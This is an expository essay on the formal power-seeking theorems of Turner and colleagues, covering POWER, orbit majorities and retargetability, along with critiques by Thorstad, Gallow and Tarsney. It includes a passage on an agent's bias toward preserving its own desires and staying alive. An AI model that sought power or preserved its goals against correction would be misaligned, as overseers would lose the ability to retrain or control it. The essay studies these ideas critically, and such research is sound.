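At the fork, the agent can go left to a state L, go right to a state R, or enter a terminal state that it can never leave. (These labels are simpler than the paper's.) From L it continues to L1 or L2. At L1 it can stay or move to L2, but from L2 it must go back to L1. From R it continues to R1 or R2, and it can stay in either or move between them.

A *visit distribution* adds up how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted by the discount rate γ. At γ = ½, an agent that goes left and then stays at L1 gives a weight of 1 to the fork, ½ to L and ½ to L1 (¼ + ⅛ + …). If it goes to L1 and then alternates with L2, L1's ½ splits into ⅓ for L1 and ⅙ for L2.

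A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by that state's weight, so it is linear in the rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertainty about the environment, makes this linearity central to its treatment of unknown rewards. The environment determines which visit distributions are possible, and the goal determines which of them is best.

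### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An obvious measure is the value of the best policy from a state, averaged over a probability distribution of reward functions. But this credits the agent with the reward of its current state, which it can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER corrects both faults:

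POWER(s) = average over reward functions R of (1 − γ)/γ × [best value from s − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the current reward. The weights on all later visits sum to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front rescales that sum to 1, which makes POWER a weighted average of future rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ = ½. An agent in the terminal state collects the same reward forever, so that state's POWER is ½, the average of one draw. An agent at R1 can spend its whole future in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages ⅔, so R1 has a POWER of ⅔.

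L1 falls in between. If the agent stays there, its whole future has the reward of L1. If it alternates, L2 gets ⅔ of the future weight and L1 gets ⅓. The better of the two policies is worth

⅓ R(L1) + ⅔ max{R(L1), R(L2)},

which averages ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ⅔ = 11/18, or about 0.61. The shortfall from ⅔ arises because the agent can't stay at L2. It disappears as γ approaches 0, when only the next step matters and an agent at L1 can choose either state for it.

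### Which distribution?

The ranking depends on the distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that the terminal state has the most POWER if all the probability is on the goal that rewards only that state. A goal that also gives some reward to the left pair reverses the whole ranking.

| State | POWER with uniform rewards | All probability on: terminal 1, the rest 0 | All probability on: terminal 1, L1 and L2 ½, the rest 0 |
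|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 11/18 | 0 | 1/2 |
| R1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent's goal is unsettled, someone has to say where the distribution over goals comes from, which again raises the problem of how to weight them. If the distribution is left open, "R1 has more POWER than the terminal state" is indeterminate, because it is true on some distributions and false on others. If all the probability is on one goal, POWER measures only how well the agent can achieve that goal from a given state, so a claim about the agent's power is then only a claim about its goal.

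The comparison holds without exception if we admit only distributions that draw every state's reward independently from the same source. Shuffling the states leaves such a distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and whatever holds for most of the orbit holds for that distribution. On every such distribution, R1 therefore has at least as much POWER as L1, and L1 has at least as much as the terminal state. But agreement across these distributions doesn't imply agreement across goals. The uniform distribution, for instance, still gives some probability to goals that are best served by entering the terminal state.

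### When more options win the vote

Turner and colleagues prove an orbit majority for arbitrary reward distributions in Proposition 6.6, which compares two states, s and s′. A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if it is the only best one for some reward function and some discount rate. If the visit distributions available from s contain a copy, made by swapping states in pairs, of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside this copy, the reverse claim fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

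R1 and L1 meet both conditions. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay at L1" into "stay at R1", and "alternate between L1 and L2" into "alternate between R1 and R2". An agent at R1 can do both of these. It can also move to R2 and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left.

According to the paper's footnote on this environment, majorities for pairs of states need not hold jointly. This is easy to check in the orbit formed by the eight goals that each reward exactly one state. When POWER is measured for one goal at a time, L1 has more than the terminal state under two goals and less under one. R1 has more than L1 under two goals and less under two, and an even split is enough for an orbit majority. But no goal in the orbit ranks all three states in strict order, because each gives a positive value to at most one of them.

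Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. It compares actions a and a′ at a state s, such as going right and going left at the fork, and requires that the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. Each of its two conclusions needs a further condition:

- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions.
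- If the only way for the agent to get from s to the states beyond a and a′ is to start with one of those actions, or with another that has the same effect, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions.

The reverse claims fail at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 if a also allows a visit distribution that lies outside the copy and is non-dominated at s. Going right satisfies all these conditions. The result holds at every discount rate, whereas the main theorem used for Pac-Man covers only average reward.

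The size of the majority depends on the orbit. Of the eight single-state goals, three favour right and three favour left. Another 28 goals give a reward of 1 to exactly two states and 0 to the rest. At γ = ½, going right is the only best action under nine of them, going left under six and entering the terminal state under seven, while left and right tie for best under the other six. More of these goals therefore favour right than left, but right isn't among the best actions under 13 of the 28. If all 28 goals are admissible, "going right is optimal" is indeterminate. The same is true for any set of goals that is closed under permutation and contains one that strictly favours another action.

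### Overlaps, return journeys and awkward probabilities

These results require more than a larger number of options. *From single choice to successive choices*, a post that extends them to a series of decisions, summarises them as showing that most of an orbit favours the action with more "options" after it. Ofer, a commenter, objected that the theorems require an exact swap between sets of visit distributions, and that the summary is false if the two sets of options overlap. The reply was that the quotation marks around "options" signalled the technical meaning.

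Turner and colleagues give an example where options overlap and the action leading to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of ¾, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of ⅔. All the long-run patterns that matter after going north-east are also available after going north. But with uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north is optimal with probability ⅓, and going north-east with probability ⅔. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER is an average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action comes out best.

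Critics have also raised cycles and reversible actions, which cause trouble because of the theorems' conditions. Suppose that going left commits an agent to alternating between two states forever, while going right lets it settle in any of ten others. If a goal has a single best state among the twelve, going right is better under average reward for at least ten in twelve ways of assigning the rewards to states. But the theorems don't apply here, because they require the right side to contain a copy of the left, and swapping states can't turn alternating between two states into staying in one.

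Reversible actions break the first condition of Proposition 6.9, because an agent that can return to the fork hasn't given anything up for good. Turner and colleagues' treatment of POWER partly addresses this case. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A reversible step therefore changes a patient agent's POWER little, so Turner and colleagues focus on forks with irreversible actions, which they think are reasonably common.

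Chance is a more serious difficulty. In Ofer's example, one action causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, and because that exact number appears nowhere after the other action, no swap of states can produce a copy, however many options the other action leaves open. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry conditions hard to satisfy. Turner replies that environments that "almost" have the right symmetries should "almost" obey the theorems. He argues that with uniform rewards, a slight change in the visit distributions should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal. This argument seems plausible where the original majority is large, but it is not a proof.

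A series of forks adds another complication. Suppose a patient agent can stop at ending A or go on, and if it goes on, it can stop at B or go on to choose between C and D. For a goal that values all four endings differently, ¾ of the variants favour going on at the first fork, and ⅔ of those favour going on again, so only half of all variants favour going on both times. If A and B are the same ending, such as death, there are only three endings and the share is ⅔. *From single choice to successive choices* concludes more generally that an observer needs to know whether the options an agent rejects along the way are distinct.

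### At least as good under every reward function

A test for what holds under every goal needs no symmetry. Suppose that every assignment of rewards to states is admissible, and that the agent can't return to the fork. Then action a is at least as good as a′ under every reward function exactly when

every visit distribution available after a′ is a mixture of visit distributions available after a.

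A mixture is a weighted average, such as 30 per cent of one distribution and 70 per cent of another. An agent can produce any mixture by taking a and then choosing a policy at random, with the weights as probabilities. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies are exactly the corners of the set of all achievable visit distributions, so randomising among them gives the rest of the set. The test is therefore whether, for every policy available after a′, an agent that takes a could still spend the same discounted time in each state. The literature on the theorems does not seem to state this test, but it follows from standard facts about convex sets.

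One direction is simple. Suppose a visit distribution f′ after a′ is a mixture of distributions f₁, f₂ and so on after a. Under any reward function, the value of f′ is the average of their values, with the same weights. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so at least one policy after a does at least as well as f′.

For the other direction, suppose some f′ is not a mixture of the distributions after a. Each visit distribution is a point in a space with one dimension per state. The mixtures after a form a convex shape with flat sides, and f′ lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some flat surface lies between f′ and this shape. The direction perpendicular to the surface, pointing towards f′, consists of one number per state, so it is a reward function. This reward function gives f′ a higher value than every policy after a. Since every reward function is admissible,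 a′ is strictly better than a under at least one admissible goal.

We can leave many policies out of the check because those that are never the only best choice can't change the comparison. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, proves that every reward function has an optimal visit distribution that is non-dominated, meaning that it is the only best choice for some reward function.

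Going right fails the test for dominance over going left. Every policy that goes left visits L, but no mixture of policies that go right puts any weight on it. If only L is rewarded, then at γ = ½ going left is worth ½ and going right is worth 0. Going left fails against going right for the same reason, so neither action is at least as good as the other under every reward function. Adding a thousand more states on the right would increase the majority for going right, but going right would still fail the test.

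Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that these theorems assume almost nothing about how designers choose an agent's goals, which makes it hard to draw strong conclusions from them. For claims about every goal, the dominance test shows exactly how little follows from such weak assumptions. The test would be harder to pass if rewards could depend on actions as well as states. One admissible goal would then reward the agent simply for taking an alternative action a′, so no action with an alternative would pass.

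### A hub that passes

Some choices do pass the test. Suppose an agent can move either to a state x or to a hub, from which it must move to x or y at the next step. Once it reaches x or y, it stays there for good. If the agent maximises average reward, the single step at the hub doesn't matter. Going straight to x is then worth R(x), and moving to the hub is worth max{R(x), R(y)}, which can't be smaller.

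The hub is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning it is at least as good under every reward function and better under some. Even if every reward function is admissible, "Moving to the hub is an optimal choice" is still super-true, but "Moving to the hub is the only optimal choice" is not, because it is false under every goal that ranks x at least as high as y.

Moving to the hub is never worse, and if all the rewards differ, it is strictly better under half the variants of a goal. In the Pac-Man game with two fruits, surviving is then strictly better under two thirds of the variants but worse under the remaining third. The symmetry theorems require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, with other states standing in for the originals. Dominance requires the larger set to contain the originals, or at least mixtures that reproduce them. Moving to the hub meets this requirement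 because the hub leads to x itself, but surviving does not, because the fruits are only substitutes for death.

This also applies to Turner and colleagues' example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They use Proposition 6.9 to suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. Suppose the robot can still break the vase later and then do whatever it could have done by breaking it now. Waiting is then like moving to the hub, and under average reward it is at least as good as breaking the vase now for every goal, including a goal to have the vase in pieces.

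With discounting, the step at the hub has a cost or a benefit of its own. Moving to the hub is at least as good as committing to x only if

(1 − γ) R(hub) + γ max{R(x), R(y)} ≥ R(x).

If the reward at the hub is low enough, committing to x is better, however patient the agent is. If γ is 0.99, x is worth 1 and y is worth 2, the reward at the hub has to be below −98. But if x and y are both worth 1, any reward below 1 is low enough, because the agent gains nothing from the extra choice and loses a step at x. The test for dominance gives the same result, because every policy that goes through the hub gives it a weight of γ and committing to x gives it no weight, so no mixture of those policies can match committing.

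After this change, the hub is still better in four of the six possible orders of the three rewards, provided the rewards all differ and γ is close enough to 1. Committing is better only when x has the highest reward. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply here, because an agent that commits spends its whole future in one state, while every policy through the hub divides the future between two. The hub is better in most orders anyway, so the proposition's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

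Facts about the agent can restore dominance under discounting. The hub is weakly dominant if every admissible goal gives it at least as much reward as x. It is also weakly dominant, at every discount rate, if the agent must spend one step in a corridor before committing to x and every admissible goal gives the corridor and the hub the same reward. The alternative is then equally slow and the first step cancels out, so the goals can differ in every other reward.

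Dominance over all reward functions is also much more fragile than a majority. Suppose the route to the hub carries a one-in-a-million risk of destruction, and committing to x carries none. A goal that assigns −1 to being destroyed and 0 to everything else then favours committing to x, even under average reward. A slight change in the environment barely affects the majority for an action, if Turner's sketch is right, but a single new exception makes a super-true claim indeterminate.

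### Narrower sets of goals

Few agents have a goal so indeterminate that every reward function is admissible. When fewer reward functions are admissible, an action can pass the dominance test without reproducing every visit distribution of the alternative, because it only has to do well under those reward functions.

Planning researchers have long studied sets of possible reward functions, usually to work out how to act given such a set. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), for example, uses minimax regret. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function, and minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's largest regret is zero exactly when the policy is optimal under every reward function in the set. We can predict an agent's first step without such a policy. Under average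 reward, moving to the hub is optimal for every goal, but the next step depends on whether the agent prefers x or y, so no single deterministic policy is optimal for every goal.

There is a neat version of the test if the admissible set is *convex* and *compact*. Convex means that every weighted average of admissible goals is also admissible, and compact means that the rewards are bounded and the set includes its own boundary. Take any visit distribution f′ available after a′. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the following two quantities are equal, where f ranges over mixtures of the visit distributions available after a, and r over admissible goals:

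min over r of max over f of [value of f − value of f′] = max over f of min over r of [value of f − value of f′].

If the left side is at least zero, then for each goal some policy after a does at least as well as f′, and that policy may differ from goal to goal. If the right side is at least zero, then a single mixture of policies after a does at least as well as f′ under every admissible goal. Since the two sides are equal, unanimity requires such a mixture for each policy f′ after a′. When every reward function is admissible, the only mixture that does as well as f′ under all of them is f′ itself, so the condition reduces to the earlier test.

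An invented variation on the robot example shows why convexity matters. Suppose the robot maximises average reward and can either settle in a lounge or go into the hallway, from which it can reach the library or the workshop. There are only two admissible goals. One gives the library 1 and the workshop 0, the other reverses these values, and both give the lounge 0.7. "The robot will go into the hallway" is true under both goals, because each makes either the library or the workshop worth 1. But no single mixture of these two rooms is as good as the lounge under both goals. The most the robot can guarantee itself by mixing them is ½, which it gets by tossing a coin to choose a room.

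The even blend of the two goals values each room at ½ and the lounge at 0.7, so the lounge is best under it. Admitting the blend therefore makes the prediction indeterminate, even though the prediction is true under both original goals. Whether to admit the blend depends on the agent. An agent that is unsettled between wanting the library and wanting the workshop does not obviously half want each. If every admissible goal must make one of the rooms worth 1, the blend is excluded. That requirement is a penumbral connection of the kind Fine described.

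However, we can't exclude it if past behaviour is all that fixes an agent's goal. On this view, a reward function is admissible whenever it makes the agent's past behaviour optimal at a given discount rate. Each past choice then requires that one visit distribution be worth at least as much as its rivals. Values are linear in the rewards, so if two reward functions both meet that requirement, every blend of them does too. Suppose we have only seen a robot choose between rooms and a broom cupboard. Its behaviour might fit the library goal, the workshop goal and every blend of them, and in that case we can't predict that it will pass up the lounge.

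## Montezuma's Revenge: retargetable decision procedures

The results for Pac-Man and the fork assume an agent that always finds an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli drop this assumption because training may not produce near-optimal behaviour. They show that the same majorities arise for many ways of making decisions, including some that ignore rewards. The result depends on whether changing an input can redirect a decision procedure whenever it favours the smaller set of outcomes. They call procedures that can be redirected in this way *retargetable*. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets.

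### Redirecting a decision

A decision procedure here is anything that takes a *parameter* θ and returns a probability for each set of outcomes. The parameter can be a reward function, but it doesn't have to represent a goal. In one version of Pac-Man, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man walks into the ghost only if θ is 1, so he survives under five of the six settings.

Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks something in A, and let φ·θ be the parameter after a shuffle φ, such as swapping two rewards. A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is a single shuffle φ for which, whatever θ is,

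if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

The shuffle has to turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. It can do anything to the other parameters. Turner and Tadepalli prove that B then has an orbit majority over A.

Larger majorities need more shuffles. Let Θ be the set of allowed parameters. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if each orbit has n shuffles φ₁, …, φₙ that meet these conditions for every allowed parameter θ in the orbit that favours A:

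- Each shuffled parameter φᵢ·θ favours B.
- Each φᵢ·θ is itself in Θ.
- Two different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different parameters that favour A.

Theorem 3.6, which also gives the n-to-1 majorities in Pac-Man, then implies that the allowed parameters that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1 in every orbit. The proof extends the pairing argument from that game. If m allowed parameters in an orbit favour A, each of the n shuffles turns them into m different parameters that favour B. No two shuffles produce the same parameter, so at least n × m parameters favour B, and all of them are allowed because they are in Θ.

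An example from the paper's appendix shows why the results of different shuffles must not overlap. Suppose the parameter assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to death, the cherry and the apple, and Pac-Man dies if their numbers, in that order, are 1, 3, 2 or 2, 1, 3 or 3, 2, 1. Swapping death's number with either the cherry's or the apple's always gives an order under which he survives. But both swaps produce the same three surviving orders, so the orbit contains three orders under which he dies and only three under which he survives.

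The requirement that shuffled parameters stay in Θ matters most when Θ contains only some of the possible goals. If every goal in Θ ranks death highest, each swap produces a goal outside Θ, so a Pac-Man who maximises utility is not retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply. Each goal in Θ that favours death must come with n goals in Θ that favour fruit, but Θ may contain a goal that favours fruit without the matching goal that favours death.

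### Three ways to make a first move

At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Turner and Tadepalli put only "down" in set A and the other four actions in set B, then compare several ways of choosing. A reward maximiser takes the action with the highest reward and breaks ties at random. A random chooser picks each action with probability 1/5. A stubborn chooser always goes down.

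Five different rewards can be assigned to the five actions in 120 ways. "Down" gets the highest reward in 24 of them, and one of the other four actions gets it in the remaining 96. The table treats all 120 variants as allowed.

| Procedure | Probability of a B action | "B is likelier than A" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 1 under 80% of variants, 0 under 20% | indeterminate |
| Random chooser | 0.8 under every variant | true under every variant |
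| Stubborn chooser | 0 under every variant | false under every variant |

Averaged over the variants, the maximiser and the random chooser both pick a B action with probability 0.8. But B is likelier than A under every variant only for the random chooser, whose choice doesn't depend on its rewards. The stubborn chooser also ignores its rewards, so its choice doesn't change between variants, and B is never likelier than A. Even the random chooser still goes down one time in five, so no variant guarantees that it will pick a B action.

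The maximiser is retargetable because swapping the rewards for "down" and "jump" turns any reward function that favours "down" into one that favours "jump". There are four such swaps, one for each action in B, so the maximiser is 4-fold retargetable, which gives the four-to-one majority. The random chooser is only trivially retargetable, because no parameter makes "down" more likely than the rest. The stubborn chooser isn't retargetable, since it goes down after any swap.

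Retargetability describes what a swap does to the parameters that favour A, meaning those that make A more likely than B. Any such parameter is a counterexample to the claim that B is at least as likely as A under every parameter. If that claim is true, there are no parameters to retarget.

### Between chance and maximisation

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of majority for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, provided that B contains n copies of A. This includes procedures that minimise utility. If Pac-Man always chose the worst of his three endings, he would still survive under four of the six variants of a goal that assigns them utilities of 10, 5 and 0, so the majority can't depend on survival being good for him.

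Some of these procedures respond to their rewards only weakly, and for them the universal claim can come out true. One draws k actions at random, possibly with repeats, and takes the best of those drawn. The paper proves a majority for every k but doesn't ask when B is likelier under all parameters. The answer is easy to calculate. The parameters most favourable to "down" make it the only best action, and the procedure then takes it whenever it is drawn, with probability

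1 − (4/5)ᵏ.

With three draws this is 0.488, so B is more likely than A under every reward function. With four draws it is 0.590, so B is less likely than A under any reward function that ranks "down" highest, which makes the claim indeterminate.

A *quantiliser* chooses at random from the best fraction q of its options. With five equally weighted actions, it takes "down" with a probability of at most 1/(5q). B is therefore more likely under every reward function if q is above 0.4, but not under every one if q is below 0.4. A *satisficer* chooses at random from the options that reach some threshold. If a satisficing Pac-Man has a threshold of 3 and the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, two endings always qualify, so death has a probability of at most ½ and is never more likely than survival. But if the utilities are 10, 0 and 0, death is the only ending that qualifies in one variant,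 so Pac-Man is certain to die in that variant.

In these cases, the universal claim holds because the goal has too little influence on the procedure's choice to outweigh the larger number of other options. Closer optimisation gives goals more influence, including those that favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a learner that has to discover the rewards by trial and error. It usually takes the action it currently rates best, but explores at random with probability ε. After T trials it settles on the action with the highest estimate. If one action has the highest reward, they show that the learner ends up choosing it with probability at least

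1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ.

They take T = 100, treat this probability as close to 1, and conclude that the learner is 4-fold retargetable. The bound is about 0.92 if ε is 0.1, but only about 0.025 if ε is 0.001, so the argument works only if the learner explores enough.

### Two majorities that disagree

The result also depends on what the rewards are attached to. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it goes down. If the parameter attaches rewards to first moves, 80 per cent of the variants of a goal with five different values favour one of the other actions, all of which are fatal. If it attaches rewards to where the player ends up, most variants favour staying alive, and so favour going down. The two majorities concern different kinds of goal, so anyone who wants to say what "most goals" favour must first decide whether an agent cares about its actions or their consequences.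 An agent whose goal is unsettled may have admissible goals of both kinds.

The rest of Turner and Tadepalli's analysis is about consequences, in particular whether the player leaves the first room. They let the reward depend on the game's screen after 1,000 steps. Some screens can appear only if the player has left the room. They argue that there are vastly more of these than of the others, because leaving gives access to more rooms, more combinations of items and more possible scores. They don't count the screens, but they prove that if those that require leaving outnumber the others by at least n to 1, a maximiser leaves under at least n times as many variants of the reward function as it stays under.

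The proof must cover a player that leaves the room, comes back and finishes on a screen it could have reached without leaving. That player still left, so these cases can only add to the majority in favor of leaving. For every reward function, a player that randomly picks a possible final screen and then a way to reach it is more likely to leave than to stay.

If any reward function over final screens is allowed, "the maximiser leaves" is indeterminate, however large n is. Turner and Tadepalli give an exception, a reward of 1 for the opening position and 0 for everything else, and write that any reasonable learning algorithm would then learn to stay put.

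### Keys, swords and exploration

Designers seldom score every possible screen separately. In a more realistic version of the problem, the player gets a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end, so the parameter consists of four numbers, the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet. The only item in the first room is the key. Turner and Tadepalli swap the key's value with those of the other three items to prove a majority of at least three to one in favour of leaving the room, assuming that the player maximises reward and the values are positive.

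Turner and Tadepalli also describe a smaller case, in which the player can explore three rooms beyond the first. If the player stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it explores, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. When every item has a positive value, a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone, so a maximiser leaves the first room under every allowed parameter. Turner and Tadepalli's learner need not find the best policy, so they claim only that it is retargetable, which implies that it leaves under a majority of parameters.

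This agreement is consistent with the earlier result that a set of goals closed under permutation can't be unanimous. That result was about shuffling the values of outcomes, which here are whole inventories, and such a shuffle could make a key worth more than a key and a sword. Swapping the values of two items always gives another allowed goal, but it can never do this. The allowed goals agree because in all of them the values of items are positive and add up. If a sword could have a negative value, a player might do best to finish with only the key, and would no longer have this reason to leave.

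Whether a learner leaves the first room also depends on what it can discover. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored zero on the game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer from this that it never reached even the first key. A learner that never reaches an item gets zero reward at every step, so the items' values can't affect what it learns. DQN therefore stays in the first room under every assignment of values.

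Turner and Tadepalli reason that if a better learner, one that can explore three more rooms, settles for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values will make it leave for the sword. Whether this learner leaves therefore depends on what the items are worth. DQN stays whatever their values, and a perfect maximiser leaves whenever those values are all positive.

If a reward function makes every item worthless, shuffling the items' values changes nothing. Turner and Tadepalli note that policies trained without any reward signal tend to stay in the first room. This reward function therefore favours staying, and no shuffle can turn it into one that favours leaving, so a learner can't be even simply retargetable if the function is allowed. They exclude it from their analysis of learning algorithms. If the reward function stands for an agent's goal, we can exclude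 this one only if some fact about the agent rules out indifference to all the items.

The claims about more powerful algorithms are conjectures. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which is designed to explore thoroughly, to be more retargetable than DQN. They also expect that if, as a procedure runs longer, its choices approach those of a procedure with a majority, it will have the same majority after some finite time. They speculate that impressive algorithms tend to be retargetable because people can direct them to many different tasks. They therefore suggest that sufficiently capable training methods would produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward functions. They add that their results don't prove this and don't apply to agents whose decisions are not retargetable.

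### Training runs and goals

For a trained agent, the parameter θ is an input to training. Turner and Tadepalli state that retargetability belongs to the training process, and power-seeking to the policy it produces. Training with a given θ produces one of several possible policies, each with some probability, and each policy leads to certain courses of play with some probability. The probability of leaving, given θ, is therefore an average over all the policies that training with θ might produce. Different values of θ correspond to different training runs, so a result that holds for most values means that most of those runs would tend to produce an agent that leaves.

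An existing agent came from one run. Its developers usually know θ exactly, because they chose it, but the goal that the run gave the agent may be unsettled. Suppose a run rewards only keys, and the resulting agent's behaviour fits the goals of having keys and opening doors equally well. Swapping the values of keys and swords gives the parameter of another possible run, which might have produced an agent that wants swords. But this doesn't make having swords an admissible goal for the first agent. "It will leave the room" is true under every admissible goal if having keys and opening doors both favour leaving, and Theorem 3.6 counts neither of these goals.

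Elstner makes a similar distinction in an online exchange about the theorems. A commenter had objected that they describe many agents trained on different utility functions, and so don't show that any particular agent will probably seek power. Elstner answered that θ is a property of the training procedure, not of the agent, and that the paper isn't about trained agents. He accepted the objection to Turner's own work, but thinks that Victoria Krakovna's extension of it, which considers the goals consistent with an agent's training, bears more directly on particular agents.

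Another commenter's example shows that a result that holds for most parameters may do little to restrict a single run. An agent can end a game at any of a million steps, and each possible reward function rewards stopping at exactly one of them. Nearly all of these reward functions favour playing past step 436. But designers who want the agent to stop at step 436 can reward it for doing so, and the other 999,999 reward functions don't prevent this.

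Turner and Tadepalli suggest a link between parameters and goals. They speculate that a highly capable agent may come to optimise goals represented inside it, and that different reward functions would train different goals into it, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If that is right, a result that holds for most reward functions could also hold for most goals of possible agents, but it would still not show which goals are admissible for a particular agent.

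A critic of Turner's earlier work described how even this link could fail. Neural networks might learn to follow rules easily but learn to plan for outcomes only with great difficulty. Training on almost any reward function might then produce an agent that performs well without developing the instrumental goals that Bostrom predicted. This hypothetical is compatible with every theorem about optimal policies, because those theorems don't determine what training produces.

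### Reward as a goal, and Turner's later view

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that agents need not come to want what their training rewards. If he is right, the gap between parameter and goal may be large. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that training a network with rewards doesn't ensure that it will try to maximise reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli cite this argument in a footnote and concede that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals.

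In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly in response to rewards, without building a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another objection is that even a network trained with model-free methods might learn to build a model and plan with it, and what it learned might then optimise the reward.

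Whichever side of this dispute is right, a result that holds for most reward functions is not a result about an agent with an unsettled goal. If the agent wants exactly what its reward function scores, its goal is as settled as that function. If it wants something else, shuffling the reward function tells us nothing about its goal until someone explains what training on the shuffled function would produce.

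Turner later wrote in an online comment that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers. He complained that describing trained systems as having learned a reward function makes readers worse at reasoning about them. He also agreed with the critic who had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and told them that not listening had made his work far less useful.

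Turner writes on his website that the earlier paper treats reward as the agent's target "super strongly", and that the later paper, on retargetability, has the same flaw to a lesser degree. He thinks the later paper might apply to realistic agents and training processes because it doesn't depend on optimal policies. His remarks are about whether the mathematics describes the systems people train, and he doesn't withdraw any proofs in them.

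Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. If θ is such a function, it belongs to the agent rather than to its training, and Θ can be the set of functions that the agent could admissibly be said to have. Theorem 3.6 then applies directly to an agent with an unsettled goal, but only if Θ contains the shuffled version of every function that favours A. The theorem does not establish whether a given agent's Θ meets this condition.

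## Decision trees: where more power is better for every goal

The theorems about Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge work by counting the shuffled variants of a goal. To study instrumental convergence, two philosophers instead suppose that an agent's goal is drawn at random from all possible goals, and work out what the agent would probably choose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds three biases in such an agent's choices, but none towards resources or technology as such. Tarsney defines several kinds of power and shows how far an agent with a random goal would favour each. His strongest results also apply to an agent with an unsettled goal, because they don't depend on how the goal is drawn.

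### Drawing desires at random

Gallow represents the desires of his agent, Sia, by a function D that assigns a number to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out. Worlds that satisfy Sia better get higher numbers. He makes three assumptions about an observer who knows nothing about D. The observer expects every world to satisfy Sia equally well. The observer also thinks any world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Finally, learning how much Sia likes one world gives the observer no information about how much she likes the others.

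It follows that if two acts have different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however complicated the acts are. But if she has three or more acts to choose from, some can still be more likely than others to be the best of all.

This produces a bias towards leaving less to chance. Suppose D's values follow a normal distribution, with the same mean and spread for every world. Sia's expected utility for an act A is an average of D over the worlds that A might bring about, and the spread of that average is proportional to

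√(sum over all worlds W of P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability of W if she chooses A. This quantity is 1 for an act that leads to one world for certain. It is about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results and 0.5 for an act with four, because good and bad worlds tend to cancel out in an average. The certain act is therefore the most likely to be best, and also the most likely to be worst. If Sia has to choose between these three acts, their chances of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, the same figures that Gallow gives for an example of his own.

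The bias has limits in both directions. Gallow proves that when every world records which act Sia chose, each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. No act can have more than a 50 per cent chance, because it has to beat every rival to be best, and it beats any particular rival only half the time.

Gallow doubts that this bias leads to the behaviour Bostrom predicted. If Sia improves her mind, she can't foresee what she will choose afterwards, so doing so seems to leave more to chance. If she is a novel and disruptive agent, staying alive may also leave more to chance than ending her life.

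### Keeping one's desires

A second bias favours preserving desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she cares only about whether she gets a or b, she does better by keeping her desires if she prefers b, and equally well either way if she prefers a. As with the hub in the section on forks, keeping her desires is therefore an optimal choice under every desire of this kind.

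Sia might also care whether her desires change. She then compares three worlds: getting a with new desires, a with her old desires, and b with her old desires. If she keeps her desires, she can choose the better of the last two. If her values for the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability ⅔. (Gallow claims only that the probability is more than 50 per cent.) But changing is best under some desires, so if every desire is admissible, the prediction that she will keep hers is indeterminate.

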